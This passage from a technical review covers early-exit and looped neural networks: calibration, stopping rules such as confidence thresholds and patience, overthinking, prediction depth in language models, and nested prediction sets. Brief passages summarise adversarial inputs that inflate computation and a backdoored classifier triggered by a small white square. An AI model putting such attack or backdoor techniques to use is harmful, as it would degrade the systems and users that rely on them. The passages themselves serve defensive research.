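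| ImageNet, large | 74.3% | 74.8% | 0.050 | 0.032 |
| Caltech-256, large | 64.9% | 65.6% | 0.16 | 0.09 |

The repair helps most where the original network was badly calibrated, and on the small ImageNet network it made calibration worse. Across all nine combinations of dataset and network size, the repair's Laplace approximation alone improved calibration but slightly lowered accuracy, while its averaging alone raised accuracy every time. Better calibration by itself therefore did not raise accuracy, as one would expect if it changed the size of the confidences more than their order.

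Averaging could raise accuracy by improving the answers or by improving the decisions about when to stop. To separate these effects on CIFAR-100, Meronen and colleagues used the repaired network to choose when to stop but returned the original network's answers. Accuracy was higher than the original network's but lower than the fully repaired network's, so both effects contributed.

### Ensembles of exits and of networks

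Qendro, Campbell and colleagues (2021), in *Early Exit Ensembles for Uncertainty Quantification*, had already averaged the outputs of a network's exits for another purpose, to judge medical images more reliably. They report that, on three datasets, a single pass through one network gave better calibration than an ensemble of separately trained networks. The method needs every exit, so it saves no computation by stopping early.

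Ghanathe and Wilton's results are more mixed. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, averaging exits reduced the ECE from 0.416 to 0.032, while an ensemble of separate networks reduced it only to 0.115. On handwritten digits, however, averaging exits raised the ECE from 0.014 to 0.108. On a mixture of clean and corrupted inputs, it improved the type-2 AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, from 0.75 to 0.85 for digits, but only from 0.84 to 0.85 for everyday photographs and not at all for spoken commands. With their largest network, the ensemble of exits also stayed overconfident on severely corrupted images.

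SQUAD, the ensemble by Gambella and colleagues, keeps early stopping. Three early-exit networks with no shared weights run in parallel, and at each exit they vote, starting with the cheapest. Two matching votes decide the class. The system then stops only if a lower bound on the voters' average confidence exceeds the threshold:

$$\mu - t\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}} > \tau$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the $n$ confidences, and $t$ comes from the $t$-test. With two voters $t$ is 6.3, which makes the bound very sensitive to small differences. Confidences of 0.97 and 0.95 give a bound of 0.90, so a threshold of 0.95 would send the image on, but two confidences of 0.96 would pass. The bound also treats the voters as a random sample, although they were trained on the same images. Gambella and colleagues acknowledge that networks with the same biases would agree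 on their mistakes, and they search for designs that disagree more often.

On CIFAR-100, SQUAD reached 82.2% accuracy, compared with 79.3% for a single early-exit network with a similar delay. SQUAD ran three networks, so its total computation was 2.8 times as high. Stopping on the plain average confidence gave 80.0% with a quarter less delay. The single network also had a different architecture, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from the voting rule.

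### The chance of being right and the gain from continuing

All these repairs are meant to make confidence a better estimate of the chance that the current answer is right. But even with a perfect estimate, a stopping rule based on confidence can give the wrong result about whether to run more blocks.

Take two inputs and a network with two exits. Input A has a 0.3 chance of being right at both exits. Input B has a 0.7 chance at the first exit and 0.95 at the second. Suppose the first exit's confidence equals these chances exactly, 0.3 and 0.7. A threshold of 0.6 continues on A, where nothing is gained, and stops on B, where 0.25 is lost. Moving the threshold does not solve the problem:

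| Rule | Input A | Input B | Average accuracy | Continuations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold below 0.3 | stop | stop | 0.50 | 0 |
| Threshold of 0.6 | continue | stop | 0.50 | 1 |
| Threshold above 0.7 | continue | continue | 0.625 | 2 |
| Continue if the gain exceeds 0.05 | stop | continue | 0.625 | 1 |

No confidence threshold reaches an accuracy of 0.625 with one continuation, because every threshold that continues on B also continues on A.

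Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, prove the general result for cascades, where separate models of increasing size take the place of exits. If running the second model has a cost $c$, measured in units of accuracy, the best possible rule continues exactly when

$$P(\text{second right} \mid x) - P(\text{first right} \mid x) > c$$

Confidence estimates only the second term, the chance that the current exit is right. That is enough when the inputs the current exit is least likely to get right are also the ones that would gain most from the later model. For example, if the later model is right 95% of the time on every kind of input, the gain is 0.95 minus the current chance, so ranking inputs by confidence gives the ideal order. Jitkrittum and colleagues offer this as part of the reason why a simple confidence threshold works so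 well in practice.

Research has identified three situations where passing inputs to a later model based on the first model's low confidence fails. If the later model is a specialist, it may receive inputs it cannot handle. If some labels are random, both models are at chance on those inputs, and the extra computation is wasted. If the test data differ from the training data, the two models may lose accuracy to different degrees. In one experiment, the first model recognised all ImageNet classes, while the second was trained on all the dog photographs but only 2% or 4% of the others. A rule that also used the second model's confidence was clearly more accurate than one that used only the first's. When the second model was trained on all the photographs, the rule improved accuracy little.

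Such a rule needs the second model's output to decide whether to run that model, so it is useful only as a benchmark. Jitkrittum and colleagues therefore trained a small network to predict the gain using the first model's probabilities. The network beat plain confidence in all three situations, but it overfitted its training data in a variant where the specialist had seen 8% of the other photographs.

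The exits of one network learn from the same data, so they are less likely to be specialists. Inputs like A, on which no exit is right, can still occur in any network.

The best use of extra computation also depends on the task. *Window-Based Early-Exit Cascades for Uncertainty Estimation* (2023) found that a single threshold raised accuracy with little extra computation, but needed much more to better separate reliable from unreliable answers. When a system has to accept or reject an answer, extra computation is valuable for inputs near the border between acceptance and rejection. The system can stop early both when an answer is clearly confident enough to accept and when it is far too uncertain.

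### Why calibrated exits are not enough

Kubaty and colleagues use this to argue against calibration as the goal for early-exit networks. Under canonical calibration, the strongest form, an exit gives every class its true probability for every input: $f^m_y(x) = P(y \mid x)$. If all the exits are canonically calibrated, they all compute the same function, so the later exits add nothing and the designer should keep only the first. An early-exit network is useful only if its exits fall short of this ideal in different ways.

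Ordinary confidence calibration is weaker, because it only requires the probabilities to be right on average over inputs with the same confidence. Calibrated exits can therefore differ, and later ones are not guaranteed to be better. Suppose one exit gives each of 100 photographs of horses and cows a 0.7 chance of being a horse, and 70 of them are horses. Another exit splits them into two groups of 50, with chances of 0.95 and 0.45. Both exits are calibrated. The first answers "horse" every time and is right on 70%, while the second answers "horse" for the 0.95 group and "cow" for the 0.45 group and is right on 75% on average.

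Continuing improves the answers if the exit with two groups comes later and makes them worse if it comes first. Calibration is perfect in either case, so a designer can't use it to decide which network is worth running to the end.

The condition that does matter is refinement: each exit's groups must subdivide those of the exit before it. Let $\Phi_m$ be the grouping at exit $m$ and $\Delta_m$ the exit's excess risk, which is its expected cross-entropy loss beyond the unavoidable minimum. Kubaty and colleagues prove that if the exits are calibrated on their groups and exit $e$ refines exit $m$, then

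$$\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta_m - \Delta_e \mid \Phi_m\big] = I\big(y;\, \Phi_e \mid \Phi_m\big) \ge 0$$

The right-hand side is the mutual information, which is how much the finer grouping adds to what the coarser one tells us about the label. It cannot be negative, so going deeper never raises the expected loss within a group. In the example, the expected loss falls from 0.61 to 0.44, and the difference of 0.17 is the information gained by splitting the group. The theorem has limited practical use so far because Kubaty and colleagues have no method for making exits refine one another, and they say measuring the groupings in a real network would be nearly impossible.

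### Predicting whether to stop

Their practical proposal is to change what the score at each exit predicts. The network should stop at an exit if the answer there is correct or if no later exit would be correct, and otherwise continue. Early-Exit Failure Prediction (EEFP) measures how well a score predicts this decision. It is an AUROC, the probability that the score is higher for an input where the network should stop than for one where it should continue.

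This target reverses the order of inputs A and B. Suppose both exits give the same answer on A, and the second exit is correct on B whenever the first is. Stopping is then always right on A. On B, it is right with probability 0.7 + 0.05 = 0.75, the chance that the first exit is correct plus the chance that neither is. With a stopping threshold of 0.9 on this probability, the network would stop on A and continue on B.

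To estimate the probability, Kubaty and colleagues freeze the network and train a small corrector for each exit on held-out images. The corrector receives the exit's five highest class probabilities and the probabilities that earlier exits gave to the same classes. It adds about 0.001% to the computation. They compared it with the original network and with temperature scaling on a 34-layer network for Tiny ImageNet:

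| Method | Accuracy at 25% of full computation | At 50% | At 75% | ECE | EEFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 48.2% | 62.4% | 65.7% | 0.13 | 0.73 |
| Temperature scaling | 48.9% | 63.0% | 65.7% | 0.02 | 0.74 |
| Corrector without earlier exits | 50.8% | 63.4% | 66.2% | 0.25 | 0.77 |
| Corrector with earlier exits | 50.7% | 64.1% | 67.0% | 0.26 | 0.78 |

Temperature scaling removed most of the calibration error and gained at most 0.7 points of accuracy. The corrector gained up to 2.5 points but doubled the original network's expected calibration error. The probabilities from earlier exits helped at the two larger budgets, which is modest evidence that the trajectory holds information about when to stop. On ImageNet, the corrector's advantage over temperature scaling was smaller, at about 0.8 points with a quarter of the computation and less than 0.1 with three quarters.

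As a control, Kubaty and colleagues trained the same small network to predict only whether the current answer was right, rather than whether to stop. When both versions received just the top probability, they performed almost identically, with 48.8% accuracy at the smallest budget. With the two highest probabilities, the version that predicted whether to stop reached 49.9% and the other 49.1%. The gain from predicting whether to stop therefore depends on giving the network more than the top probability.

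They also made a calibrated MSDNet overconfident by multiplying its temperatures by 0.3, which improved its trade-off between accuracy and computation. At a temperature of 0.3, the two predictions at the start of this section have confidences of 0.59 and 0.77 instead of 0.45 and 0.40, so the prediction with the clearer lead now ranks higher. A low temperature thus makes confidence behave more like the margin. This may explain the improvement, although Kubaty and colleagues did not test this.

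The EEFP target is the same whether the right answer would come at the next exit or the last, although reaching the last exit takes much more computation. More importantly for a user, a high score no longer suggests that the answer is right, because hopeless inputs also receive high scores. A network that stops on this score needs a separate measure of confidence so that the user can judge whether to trust the answer.

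### Confident tokens and wrong sums

In a language model, the exit rule applies to one token at a time, and an answer may contain hundreds. Kaplan trained the exits to reproduce the token that the full model would choose, then looked for the lowest confidence threshold at which 90% of the tokens produced at early exits were acceptable. A token was acceptable if it was among the most probable tokens that together hold 90% of the full model's probability.

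That threshold varied widely with the kind of text. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, it was 0.30 on arithmetic word problems, 0.89 on explanations in English and 0.98 on the same explanations in Chinese. A single threshold safe for all three would have to be 0.98, and only half of the arithmetic tokens would then leave early, compared with 96% at 0.30.

Yet the thresholds that passed this test did not preserve correct answers. Kaplan gave 60 new arithmetic problems to three models, each of which solved all 60 when run in full. With an exit halfway up and a threshold of 0.7, well above the 0.30 that passed the test for the smallest model, they solved 10, 12 and 28. Raising the threshold to 0.85 increased the scores to 11, 34 and 40. In the model that solved 12, arithmetic had the highest share of acceptable early tokens of the seven kinds of text, at 87%.

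A typical solution has about 200 tokens, of which perhaps five contain the answer, so errors in those five barely affect the average. The test is also lenient at those positions, because many digits can seem plausible before the model has finished the calculation. Errors then spread, because each early token becomes part of the text the model uses to predict the next. High confidence at these exits mostly indicates that the full model would accept the token, which is a poor guide to whether the whole answer is correct.

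### Inputs that keep confidence low

An attacker can also manipulate how much computation a network uses when its exits depend on a confidence threshold. Hong, Kaya and colleagues (2020) showed in *A Panda?* that image changes too small for people to notice can keep confidence low at nearly every exit, so the network runs almost to the end. Across several image classifiers, such changes removed 90% to 100% of the benefit of early exits. When a small device ran the first layers and a remote server ran the rest, responses took 1.5 to 5 times as long. Training on altered images, the standard defence against manipulated inputs, gave only limited protection.

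Changes designed to cause wrong answers usually did not lengthen computation. In one network, they cut accuracy from 89% to 10% while inputs exited slightly earlier than before, because the early exits assigned high confidence to the wrong class. A quick, confident answer therefore does not rule out manipulation, although unusually long computation can be a sign of it.

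## Agreement and change between successive answers

A confidence threshold uses one exit at a time, but the exits also produce a sequence of answers, and the sequence carries information of its own. Suppose a network with five exits gives these answers for one photograph:

| Exit | Answer | Agreements in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | cat | 0 |
| 2 | dog | 0 |
| 3 | dog | 1 |
| 4 | dog | 2 |
| 5 | dog | 3 |

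The prediction depth is the first exit after which the answer stays the same, here exit 2. Finding it requires running the whole network, because a switch back to "cat" at exit 5 would have made it 5. Patience is a stopping rule that works while the network is still running. It counts how many times in a row an exit has repeated the previous exit's answer, and stops the network when the count reaches a preset number. With a patience of two, this network stops at exit 4 and returns "dog", regardless of what exit 5 would have output.

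Suppose exit 1 classifies an image as a cat and every later exit classifies it as a dog. If the animal is a dog, the computation after exit 2 was wasted. If it is a cat, the later layers replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2018), in *Shallow-Deep Networks*, call both cases overthinking, the first wasteful and the second destructive. In the second case, the later exits agree with one another but are all wrong.

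### Answers that settle early

Most networks have no exits, so Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, measured prediction depth from the features at several layers. At each of these layers, the 30 training images with features most similar to a given image's voted on its class. The prediction depth is the first layer where the vote matches the network's final answer at that layer and every later one.

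"Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty" describes training 250 copies of an 18-layer ResNet on each of four image datasets, using a random 90% of the training images for each copy. For the held-out images, the paper compares prediction depth, the layer at which the network's answer settled, with whether the network classified the image correctly. On all four datasets, answers that settled in earlier layers were more often right.

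Baldock and colleagues also used the copies to measure consistency separately from accuracy. For each image, they found the class that most copies chose and the share of copies that chose it. When the prediction for an image settled early on average, nearly all the copies agreed, whether or not the majority was right. Early settling is therefore a sign that training the network again would give the same answer. It correlates with accuracy because consistent answers are usually correct.

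The exceptions are images that look like members of another class. For example, these networks mistake birds in flight against a blue background for aeroplanes. The prediction for such an image settles early, and almost every copy of the network gives the same wrong answer, so prediction depth can't flag these errors.

Prediction depth also shares information with the final output. In VGG-16, a 16-layer network, an image's average prediction depth had a correlation of −0.70 with the gap between the two highest logits in the last layer. Baldock and colleagues compared depth with accuracy without controlling for the final output, so their results don't show how much depth would add to that output as a predictor of accuracy.

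### Right answers that later layers undo

Kaya and colleagues measured how often destructive overthinking occurs by attaching six internal classifiers to already trained image networks, at points from about 15% to 90% of the full computation. In their main test case, a VGG-16, they trained only the new classifiers, so the original network's answers did not change. The network correctly classified 59% of a set of small photographs in 200 classes. On another 16%, about two fifths of its errors, the final answer was wrong but at least one internal classifier was right. Across their networks and datasets, this share of errors reached about half.

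These figures make the later layers look worse than they are. The first internal classifier was right on 24% of the photographs, and only about an eighth of those ended up wrong, while the later layers more than doubled the overall accuracy. The 75% figure counts a photograph as correct if any of the seven answers is correct. No real rule could reach it, because a rule has to choose one answer without knowing which is right. If all seven classifiers guessed at random between cat and dog, at least one would still be right 99% of the time.

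Internal classifiers gave an average confidence of about 0.3 to right answers that the network later changed to wrong ones, compared with 0.6 for other right answers. A confidence threshold therefore tends not to stop the network before it makes these changes.

Baldock and colleagues report a larger gain from using an early layer's answer. On 100 photographs, the full network was right 25% of the time and the vote at layer 4 was right 98% of the time. But they chose photographs whose predictions settled in late layers when the photographs were held out of training, and in early layers when they were in the training set with their labels. Predictions for training photographs settle early when their neighbours in the early layers share their true class, so this selection favoured the early vote. The same method couldn't pick out such images among new, unlabelled ones, because it requires their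 labels.

Large swings also occur in networks designed to have exits. Jazbec, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Anytime Classification in Early-Exit Architectures by Enforcing Conditional Monotonicity*, examined MSDNet on CIFAR-100. The network's average accuracy rose at every exit, but for about 25% of the test images, the probability of the true class fell by at least 0.5 between one exit and a later one. For one image, this probability was about 0.75 at exit 2, close to zero at exit 4, about 0.80 at exits 5 and 6, and close to zero again at the last exit. About 30% of the images went from a right answer to a wrong one at some point. That count includes images on which the network later recovered, so it is not directly comparable with Kaya and colleagues' figures.

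### Stopping after repeated agreement

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2020) introduced patience as a stopping rule for language classifiers in *BERT Loses Patience*, calling their method PABEE. They put a classifier after every layer of two 12-layer networks, BERT and ALBERT (which repeats one shared layer twelve times). When the answer is a number, two successive answers agree if they differ by less than a set tolerance.

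They prove that patience can raise accuracy as well as save time. Suppose there are two classes, $n$ internal classifiers that are each wrong with probability $q$, and a final classifier that is wrong with probability $p$. A patience of $t$ then beats running the whole network if

$$n - t < \left(\frac{1}{2q}\right)^{t}\frac{p}{q} - p$$

With 12 internal classifiers, $q = 0.2$ and $p = 0.1$, a patience of four or more is enough for early exit to be more accurate than the final classifier. The final classifier is more accurate than any other classifier in this example, but five identical answers in a row are more reliable than its answer alone.

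The proof multiplies the classifiers' error probabilities, which is valid only if they make their mistakes independently. If five classifiers are each wrong 20% of the time, they would all be wrong 0.03% of the time if their errors were independent. If they always made the same mistakes, they would all be wrong 20% of the time, and their agreement would add no evidence. Real exits share their early blocks, so they fall in between. In a simulation with independent errors, the best patience was about three, while the real ALBERT did best with six or seven. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to real classifiers improving with depth. Shared errors may also contribute, because they make each agreement weaker evidence.

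Their main comparison used a patience of six. These are the results on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another:

| Stopping rule | ALBERT: speed-up | ALBERT: accuracy | BERT: speed-up | BERT: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (all 12 layers) | 1.00 | 84.6% | 1.00 | 84.5% |
| Entropy threshold | 1.88 | 81.7% | 1.87 | 80.3% |
| Confidence threshold | 1.95 | 81.5% | 1.91 | 80.5% |
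| Patience of six | 1.57 | 85.1% | 1.62 | 83.6% |

The thresholds saved more time here, but patience was more accurate when Zhou and colleagues compared the rules at equal speed on ALBERT. Patience raised ALBERT's average score over eight language tasks from 84.4 to 85.1. On BERT, it slightly lowered accuracy on all three tasks they tested. Zhou and colleagues suspect that BERT's middle layers are less suited to classifiers because they weren't connected to an output during the original training.

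With a patience of six, the network can't stop before layer 7, and the speed-up of 1.57 means it ran about 7.6 layers on average. Most inputs must therefore have exited at layer 7 or soon after. At this setting, the patience rule behaves much like a fixed exit two thirds of the way up, with extra layers for the few inputs whose answers are still changing.

Accuracy falls if the patience is too low, because a few early classifiers can agree by accident. It also falls if the patience is too high, because a late classifier may interrupt a run of correct answers, which sends the input on to the final classifier and exposes it to overthinking. A later variant, *F-PABEE* (2023), replaces exact agreement with a similarity score between the outputs of neighbouring layers, which gives designers a second setting to adjust.

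Patience also makes a network harder to attack, since the attacker has to fool several classifiers in a row. Zhou and colleagues tested this with a program that swaps words in a sentence until the answer changes. On one inference dataset, the attack reduced the full ALBERT's accuracy from 89.6% to 5.5%. Accuracy under attack was 9.2% with a confidence threshold and 19.3% with patience, which is still very low.

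### Signals from the whole sequence

Patience reduces the sequence to a count of recent agreements. Kaya and colleagues instead measured how far all the internal outputs lie from the final one. If $p_i$ is the list of class probabilities at internal classifier $i$ and $p_{\text{final}}$ the list at the end, their confusion score is

$$\sum_i \lVert p_{\text{final}} - p_i \rVert_1$$

where the bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences over all classes. In the invented horse example, the first three exits differ from the last by 1.32, 0.96 and 0.22, which gives a score of 2.50. A photograph with the same output at every exit would score zero.

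On the VGG-16 test case, Kaya and colleagues rescaled the confusion score using its average and spread on the training images. Right answers then averaged −0.29 and wrong ones 0.71. Only 5.5% of the wrong answers had less confusion than the average right answer, whereas 24% had more confidence. This suggests that the sequence of answers reveals some confident errors that the final softmax misses. But the comparison counts only wrong answers. A fair test would also count the right answers that each signal flags, because a signal that flagged every answer would miss no errors.

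The score can also reveal tampering. Kaya and colleagues tested a network trained to respond to a hidden trigger, a small white square that made it classify almost any image as a dog. On images with the square, the fourth internal classifier was right 87% of the time, the sixth 38% and the final classifier 12%. Stopping early at a confidence of 0.8 raised accuracy on these images to 84%.

A network can also learn to interpret the sequence of answers. Iuzzolino, Mozer and Bengio (2021) did this with a cascaded network in *Improving Anytime Prediction with Parallel Cascaded Networks and a Temporal-Difference Loss*. Every block in a cascaded network updates at every step, using whatever the lower blocks have produced so far, whereas each block in an ordinary network waits for the one below it to finish. The cascaded network gives an answer at every step. Their 18-layer ResNet needs nine steps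 to reach its final output, or about 70 with a smoother delay between blocks.

They then used the sequences of logits that this network produced for 4,500 photographs to train a small recurrent network called MetaCog. Its target at each step was 1 if the current answer would stay the same at all later steps, and 0 otherwise. MetaCog thus learns to estimate, during the computation, whether the prediction depth has been reached, but not whether the answer is right.

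On 10,000 new photographs, stopping when MetaCog's output passed a threshold gave better accuracy for the time spent than stopping after the same number of steps for every image. This shows that the sequence helps predict when an answer will stop changing. But a plain confidence threshold also beat a fixed number of steps in Iuzzolino and colleagues' experiments, so the sequence may be no better than confidence at predicting this.

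They used a second version of MetaCog, without recurrence, to tell familiar kinds of images from unfamiliar ones. It received either the cascaded network's final output or its outputs at all steps. The figures are AUROCs, in this case the chance that a familiar image scores higher than an unfamiliar one:

| What MetaCog receives | Final step only | All steps |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 0.888 | 0.902 |
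| Entropy | 0.905 | 0.927 |
| All class probabilities | 0.926 | 0.957 |
| All logits | 0.967 | 0.973 |

Every row improves with the full sequence, even the one in which MetaCog already has all the final logits, which is direct evidence that a trajectory can add information to the final output. However, the gain is smallest for the logits, at 0.006, and the final logits alone do better than the full sequence of probabilities. MetaCog also trained on unfamiliar images from the same collections as the test images, which makes the task easier than detecting something wholly new. Detecting unfamiliar images is also a different task from detecting wrong answers about familiar ones.

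### Language models settle at similar depths

If language models also need more layers to settle on an answer when the input is hard, the layer at which the answer settles could help identify answers that are likely to be wrong. In *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*, Kim, Yoo and Oh (2025) tested this on five models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and 11 sets of questions, all with one-token answers such as single letters. The models had no exits, so Kim and colleagues used the Tuned Lens, a set of small trained maps that turn each layer's state into a prediction of the next token. They treated wrong answers as uncertain.

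The models gave their eventual answer a low probability through the early layers, and then that probability jumped, at about the same layer for right and wrong answers. After the jump, it was consistently lower for wrong answers.

Wrong answers did tend to settle slightly later, so prediction depth is a real but mostly weak signal of error in these models. Kim and colleagues calculated 85 correlations between prediction depth and being wrong, one for each model on each task, counting some datasets in more than one version. Of these, 81 were positive, but 58 were below 0.3 and the highest was 0.48. As a rough guide, a correlation of 0.3 corresponds to a type-2 AUROC of about 0.67 if half the answers are wrong and the depths of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width.

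They also suggest that more competent models may adapt their depth more. In two of the five models, the gap in depth between right and wrong answers was significantly larger on tasks the model was good at. The larger models showed no such trend, which counts against the idea.

The signal may be weak because each model chooses among lettered options at a nearly fixed layer. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*, looked for the layer where the rank of the eventual answer improves most on average. In a Qwen model with 36 layers, it was layer 25 on all four question sets. At that layer, accuracy rose from 26% to 87% on common-sense questions, but only from 24% to 40% on graduate-level science questions. In each of three other models, the layer was also the same or differed by at most one on nearly every set. Training on the tasks and changing the number of options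 left the layer almost unchanged.

This layer is an average over 100 questions per set, so it can hide differences between individual questions. The models also had to answer without writing out any reasoning. The pattern was less clear in word problems with free-form answers, though the top token still tended to settle around layer 25.

The signal is weak among confident answers as well, where a second opinion would be most useful. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) compared 500 confident errors with 500 confident right answers in each of several models. Both kinds settled in roughly the last 15% of the layers, with errors only slightly later. (Agreement between the repeated steps of a looped language model is a separate question, since those steps share their parameters.)

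### Making the sequence more consistent

A designer can try to prevent changes of answer instead of treating them as a warning. Jazbec and colleagues call a network conditionally monotone if, for every input, the probability of the true class never falls from one exit to the next. MSDNet already shows a rise in this probability on average over all inputs, but that is a much weaker property.

The simplest remedy they tried is to return the most confident answer so far instead of the latest one. A more effective one multiplies the exits' outputs together. If $a_i(y)$ is the logit that exit $i$ of $M$ gives to class $y$, the probability at exit $m$ is

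$$p_m(y) \propto \prod_{i=1}^{m} \max\big(a_i(y),\, 0\big)^{i/M}$$

A class with a negative logit at any exit gets a probability of zero there and at every later exit. The probabilities of the other classes change gradually. Suppose the logits for cat and dog are 3 and 2 at the first of five exits, and 2 and 3 at the second. The usual softmax at exit 2 gives dog a probability of 0.73, while the product gives it 0.52 because it also includes the first exit's logits.

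The product needs no retraining. Without it, about 30% of CIFAR-100 images went from a right answer to a wrong one at some exit; with it, 13% did. On ImageNet, the probability of the true class fell by no more than 0.01 for any test image. Average accuracy stayed about the same or improved slightly. If accuracy at each exit hardly changes while fewer right answers are lost, then fewer wrong answers must be corrected later, so the main effect is to make answers more stable. The method also makes the early exits underconfident, which worsens their calibration.

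A similar inconsistency arises when each exit gives a prediction set, a list of labels meant to contain the right one with a stated probability, such as 95%. Conformal prediction, a standard method for building these sets, uses held-out examples to choose a cut-off on the labels' scores that achieves this probability. Because each exit does this separately, the sets for one photograph might be {cat, dog}, then {dog}, then {cat, dog} again, and someone who dropped "cat" at exit 2 would have ruled it out too soon.

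Keeping only the labels that every exit has accepted prevents rejected labels from returning, but it breaks the guarantee. The 5% error rate applies to each exit separately, and different exits can miss the right label on different images, so the combined error rate with five exits could be as high as 25%.

Jazbec, Forré and colleagues (2023), in *Early-Exit Neural Networks with Nested Prediction Sets*, therefore turned to anytime-valid confidence sequences. Statisticians developed these for experiments in which someone checks the results repeatedly as data arrive, and the error rate covers all the checks together. For a classifier with exits, the procedure is as follows:

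1. At exit $t$, turn the logits into a distribution over possible lists of class probabilities. The average of these lists is $p_t$.
2. Draw one list, $\pi_t$, at random from the distribution.
3. For each label $y$, divide $p_t(y)$ by $\pi_t(y)$, and multiply the result by the ratios from all earlier exits. The running product is $R_t(y)$.
4. Reject every label whose product exceeds $1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the permitted error rate. For 5%, the limit is 20.
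5. Keep only the labels that no exit has rejected.

Suppose "fox" has average probabilities of 0.20, 0.10 and 0.10 at the first three exits, and the random draws give it 0.06, 0.02 and 0.05. The ratios of average to draw are 3.3, 5 and 2, so their running product goes from 3.3 to 16.7 to 33.3, and exit 3 rejects "fox". If the draw at exit 4 is 0.40 against an average of 0.10, the product falls to 8.3, but step 5 still keeps "fox" out.

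The guarantee depends on how the product behaves for the right label, $y^*$. Let $q_t(\pi)$ be the distribution in step 1. Imagine updating it with the knowledge that $y^*$ is right, which by Bayes' rule gives each list a new weight of $q_t(\pi)\,\pi(y^*)/p_t(y^*)$. If $\pi_t$ comes from this updated distribution, the average ratio is

$$\int \frac{p_t(y^*)}{\pi(y^*)} \cdot \frac{q_t(\pi)\,\pi(y^*)}{p_t(y^*)}\, d\pi = \int q_t(\pi)\, d\pi = 1$$

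The product for the right label therefore starts at 1 and does not rise on average. By Ville's inequality, the probability that such a non-negative quantity ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the chance of ever rejecting the right label is at most 5%, however many exits there are.

The right label is not known in advance, so Jazbec and colleagues draw from the distribution without the update, which makes the guarantee approximate. They prove a limit on the error rate that depends on how much the update would have changed the distributions, but this limit is loose. A total change of 0.01, measured as Kullback–Leibler divergence, raises it from 5% to about 15%. The evidence that the method works is therefore mainly experimental.

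They tested it on MSDNet with CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The sets were perfectly nested and still contained the right label at a high rate at every exit, whereas the overlap of ordinary conformal sets missed it more often with each exit. This success is partly due to tuning each exit on held-out images so that 95% of the sets contained the right label. The nested sets were up to about twice as large as the ordinary ones.

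Leaving out the update also raises the average ratio above 1, even for the right label, and the ratio grows as the plausible lists vary more. On an unfamiliar input, the products can rise until the procedure has rejected every label. Jazbec and colleagues treat an empty set as a warning that the input is unlike the training data. In their tests on simulated curves, where the prediction is an interval of numbers, the intervals did vanish quickly far from the data. But a set shrinks before it vanishes, and a user could mistake a small set for high confidence. In a gap between two groups of training points, the intervals were narrower than where data were plentiful.

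## How quickly a repeated computation settles

A looped network can keep applying its shared block after its answer has stopped changing, so its state may approach a limit. The speed of that approach is another possible sign of uncertainty. The simplest repeated computation acts on a single number:

$$z_{t+1} = a z_t + b$$

A fixed point is a state that a further iteration leaves unchanged. Here it is $z^* = b/(1-a)$, as long as $a$ is not 1. Subtracting it from both sides gives

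$$z_{t+1} - z^* = a\,(z_t - z^*)$$

so every iteration multiplies the distance to the fixed point by $a$. If $a = 0.5$ and $b = 3$, the fixed point is 6, and a start at zero gives 0, 3, 4.5, 5.25 and so on. The distance falls to 1% of its starting value after 7 iterations if $a$ is 0.5, and after 44 if $a$ is 0.9. Neither figure depends on whether the fixed point is the right answer. If the right answer is 5, the rule still settles on 6, and just as fast.

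Some rules never settle. With $a = 1.1$, the distance grows at every step. With $a = -1$ and $b = 1$, starting at zero gives 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, a repeating pattern called a limit cycle.

*Reversible Deep Equilibrium Models* (2025) describes the usual stopping test. Because the fixed point isn't known in advance, the test compares a tolerance with the residual, which is the size of the change between two successive states. If each step multiplies the distance to the fixed point by $a$, where $a$ is between 0 and 1, the residual is $(1-a)$ times the distance before the step. A residual of 0.01 therefore means that distance was 0.02 if $a$ is 0.5, but 0.1 if $a$ is 0.9, so the same tolerance stops a slower computation further from its fixed point.

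A network's state contains many numbers, and the equivalent of $|a| < 1$ is that the block $f$ is a contraction. This means that for some $L < 1$ and any two states $u$ and $v$,

$$\lVert f(u, x) - f(v, x) \rVert \le L\, \lVert u - v \rVert$$

By Banach's fixed-point theorem, a contraction has exactly one fixed point for each input. After $t$ iterations from any starting point, the distance to that fixed point is at most $L^t$ times the initial distance, where $L < 1$ is the contraction's Lipschitz constant.

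The number of iterations needed depends on the network's contraction rate and the difficulty of the input, according to *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth* (2026). It also depends on the starting distance from the fixed point. With a contraction rate of $a = 0.5$, coming within 0.01 of the fixed point takes 7 iterations from a distance of 1 and 10 from a distance of 10. In the equilibrium models of Bai and colleagues, the equation solver also matters, because a faster solver needs fewer steps for the same input.

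### Why slow settling might signal uncertainty

Durasov, Oner and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling Uncertainty Estimation in Iterative Neural Networks*, make the case for speed as a measure of uncertainty. Their networks feed back the answer itself:

$$y_i = f(x, y_{i-1})$$

The first iteration receives a blank answer, and each later one receives the answer before it. They compare this with a denoising autoencoder, a network that learns to turn a corrupted example into a clean one. Earlier theoretical work found that the correction such a network makes is closely related to the slope of the log probability of the data, so it moves an example towards more probable ones. By analogy, they write

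$$y_{i+1} - y_i = f(x, y_i) - y_i \;\propto\; \frac{\partial \log p(y_i \mid x)}{\partial y_i}$$

where $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to answer $y$ for input $x$. Each iteration then climbs towards the most probable answer, and the steepness of the climb determines its speed.

They distinguish three cases. On a familiar input with little noise, the probability has a sharp peak, and an answer that starts nearby reaches it quickly. On a familiar but noisy input, the peak is broader and the slope gentler, so the answer moves more slowly. On an unfamiliar input, there may be no clear peak, and the answer wanders. Slow or erratic movement would therefore indicate both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

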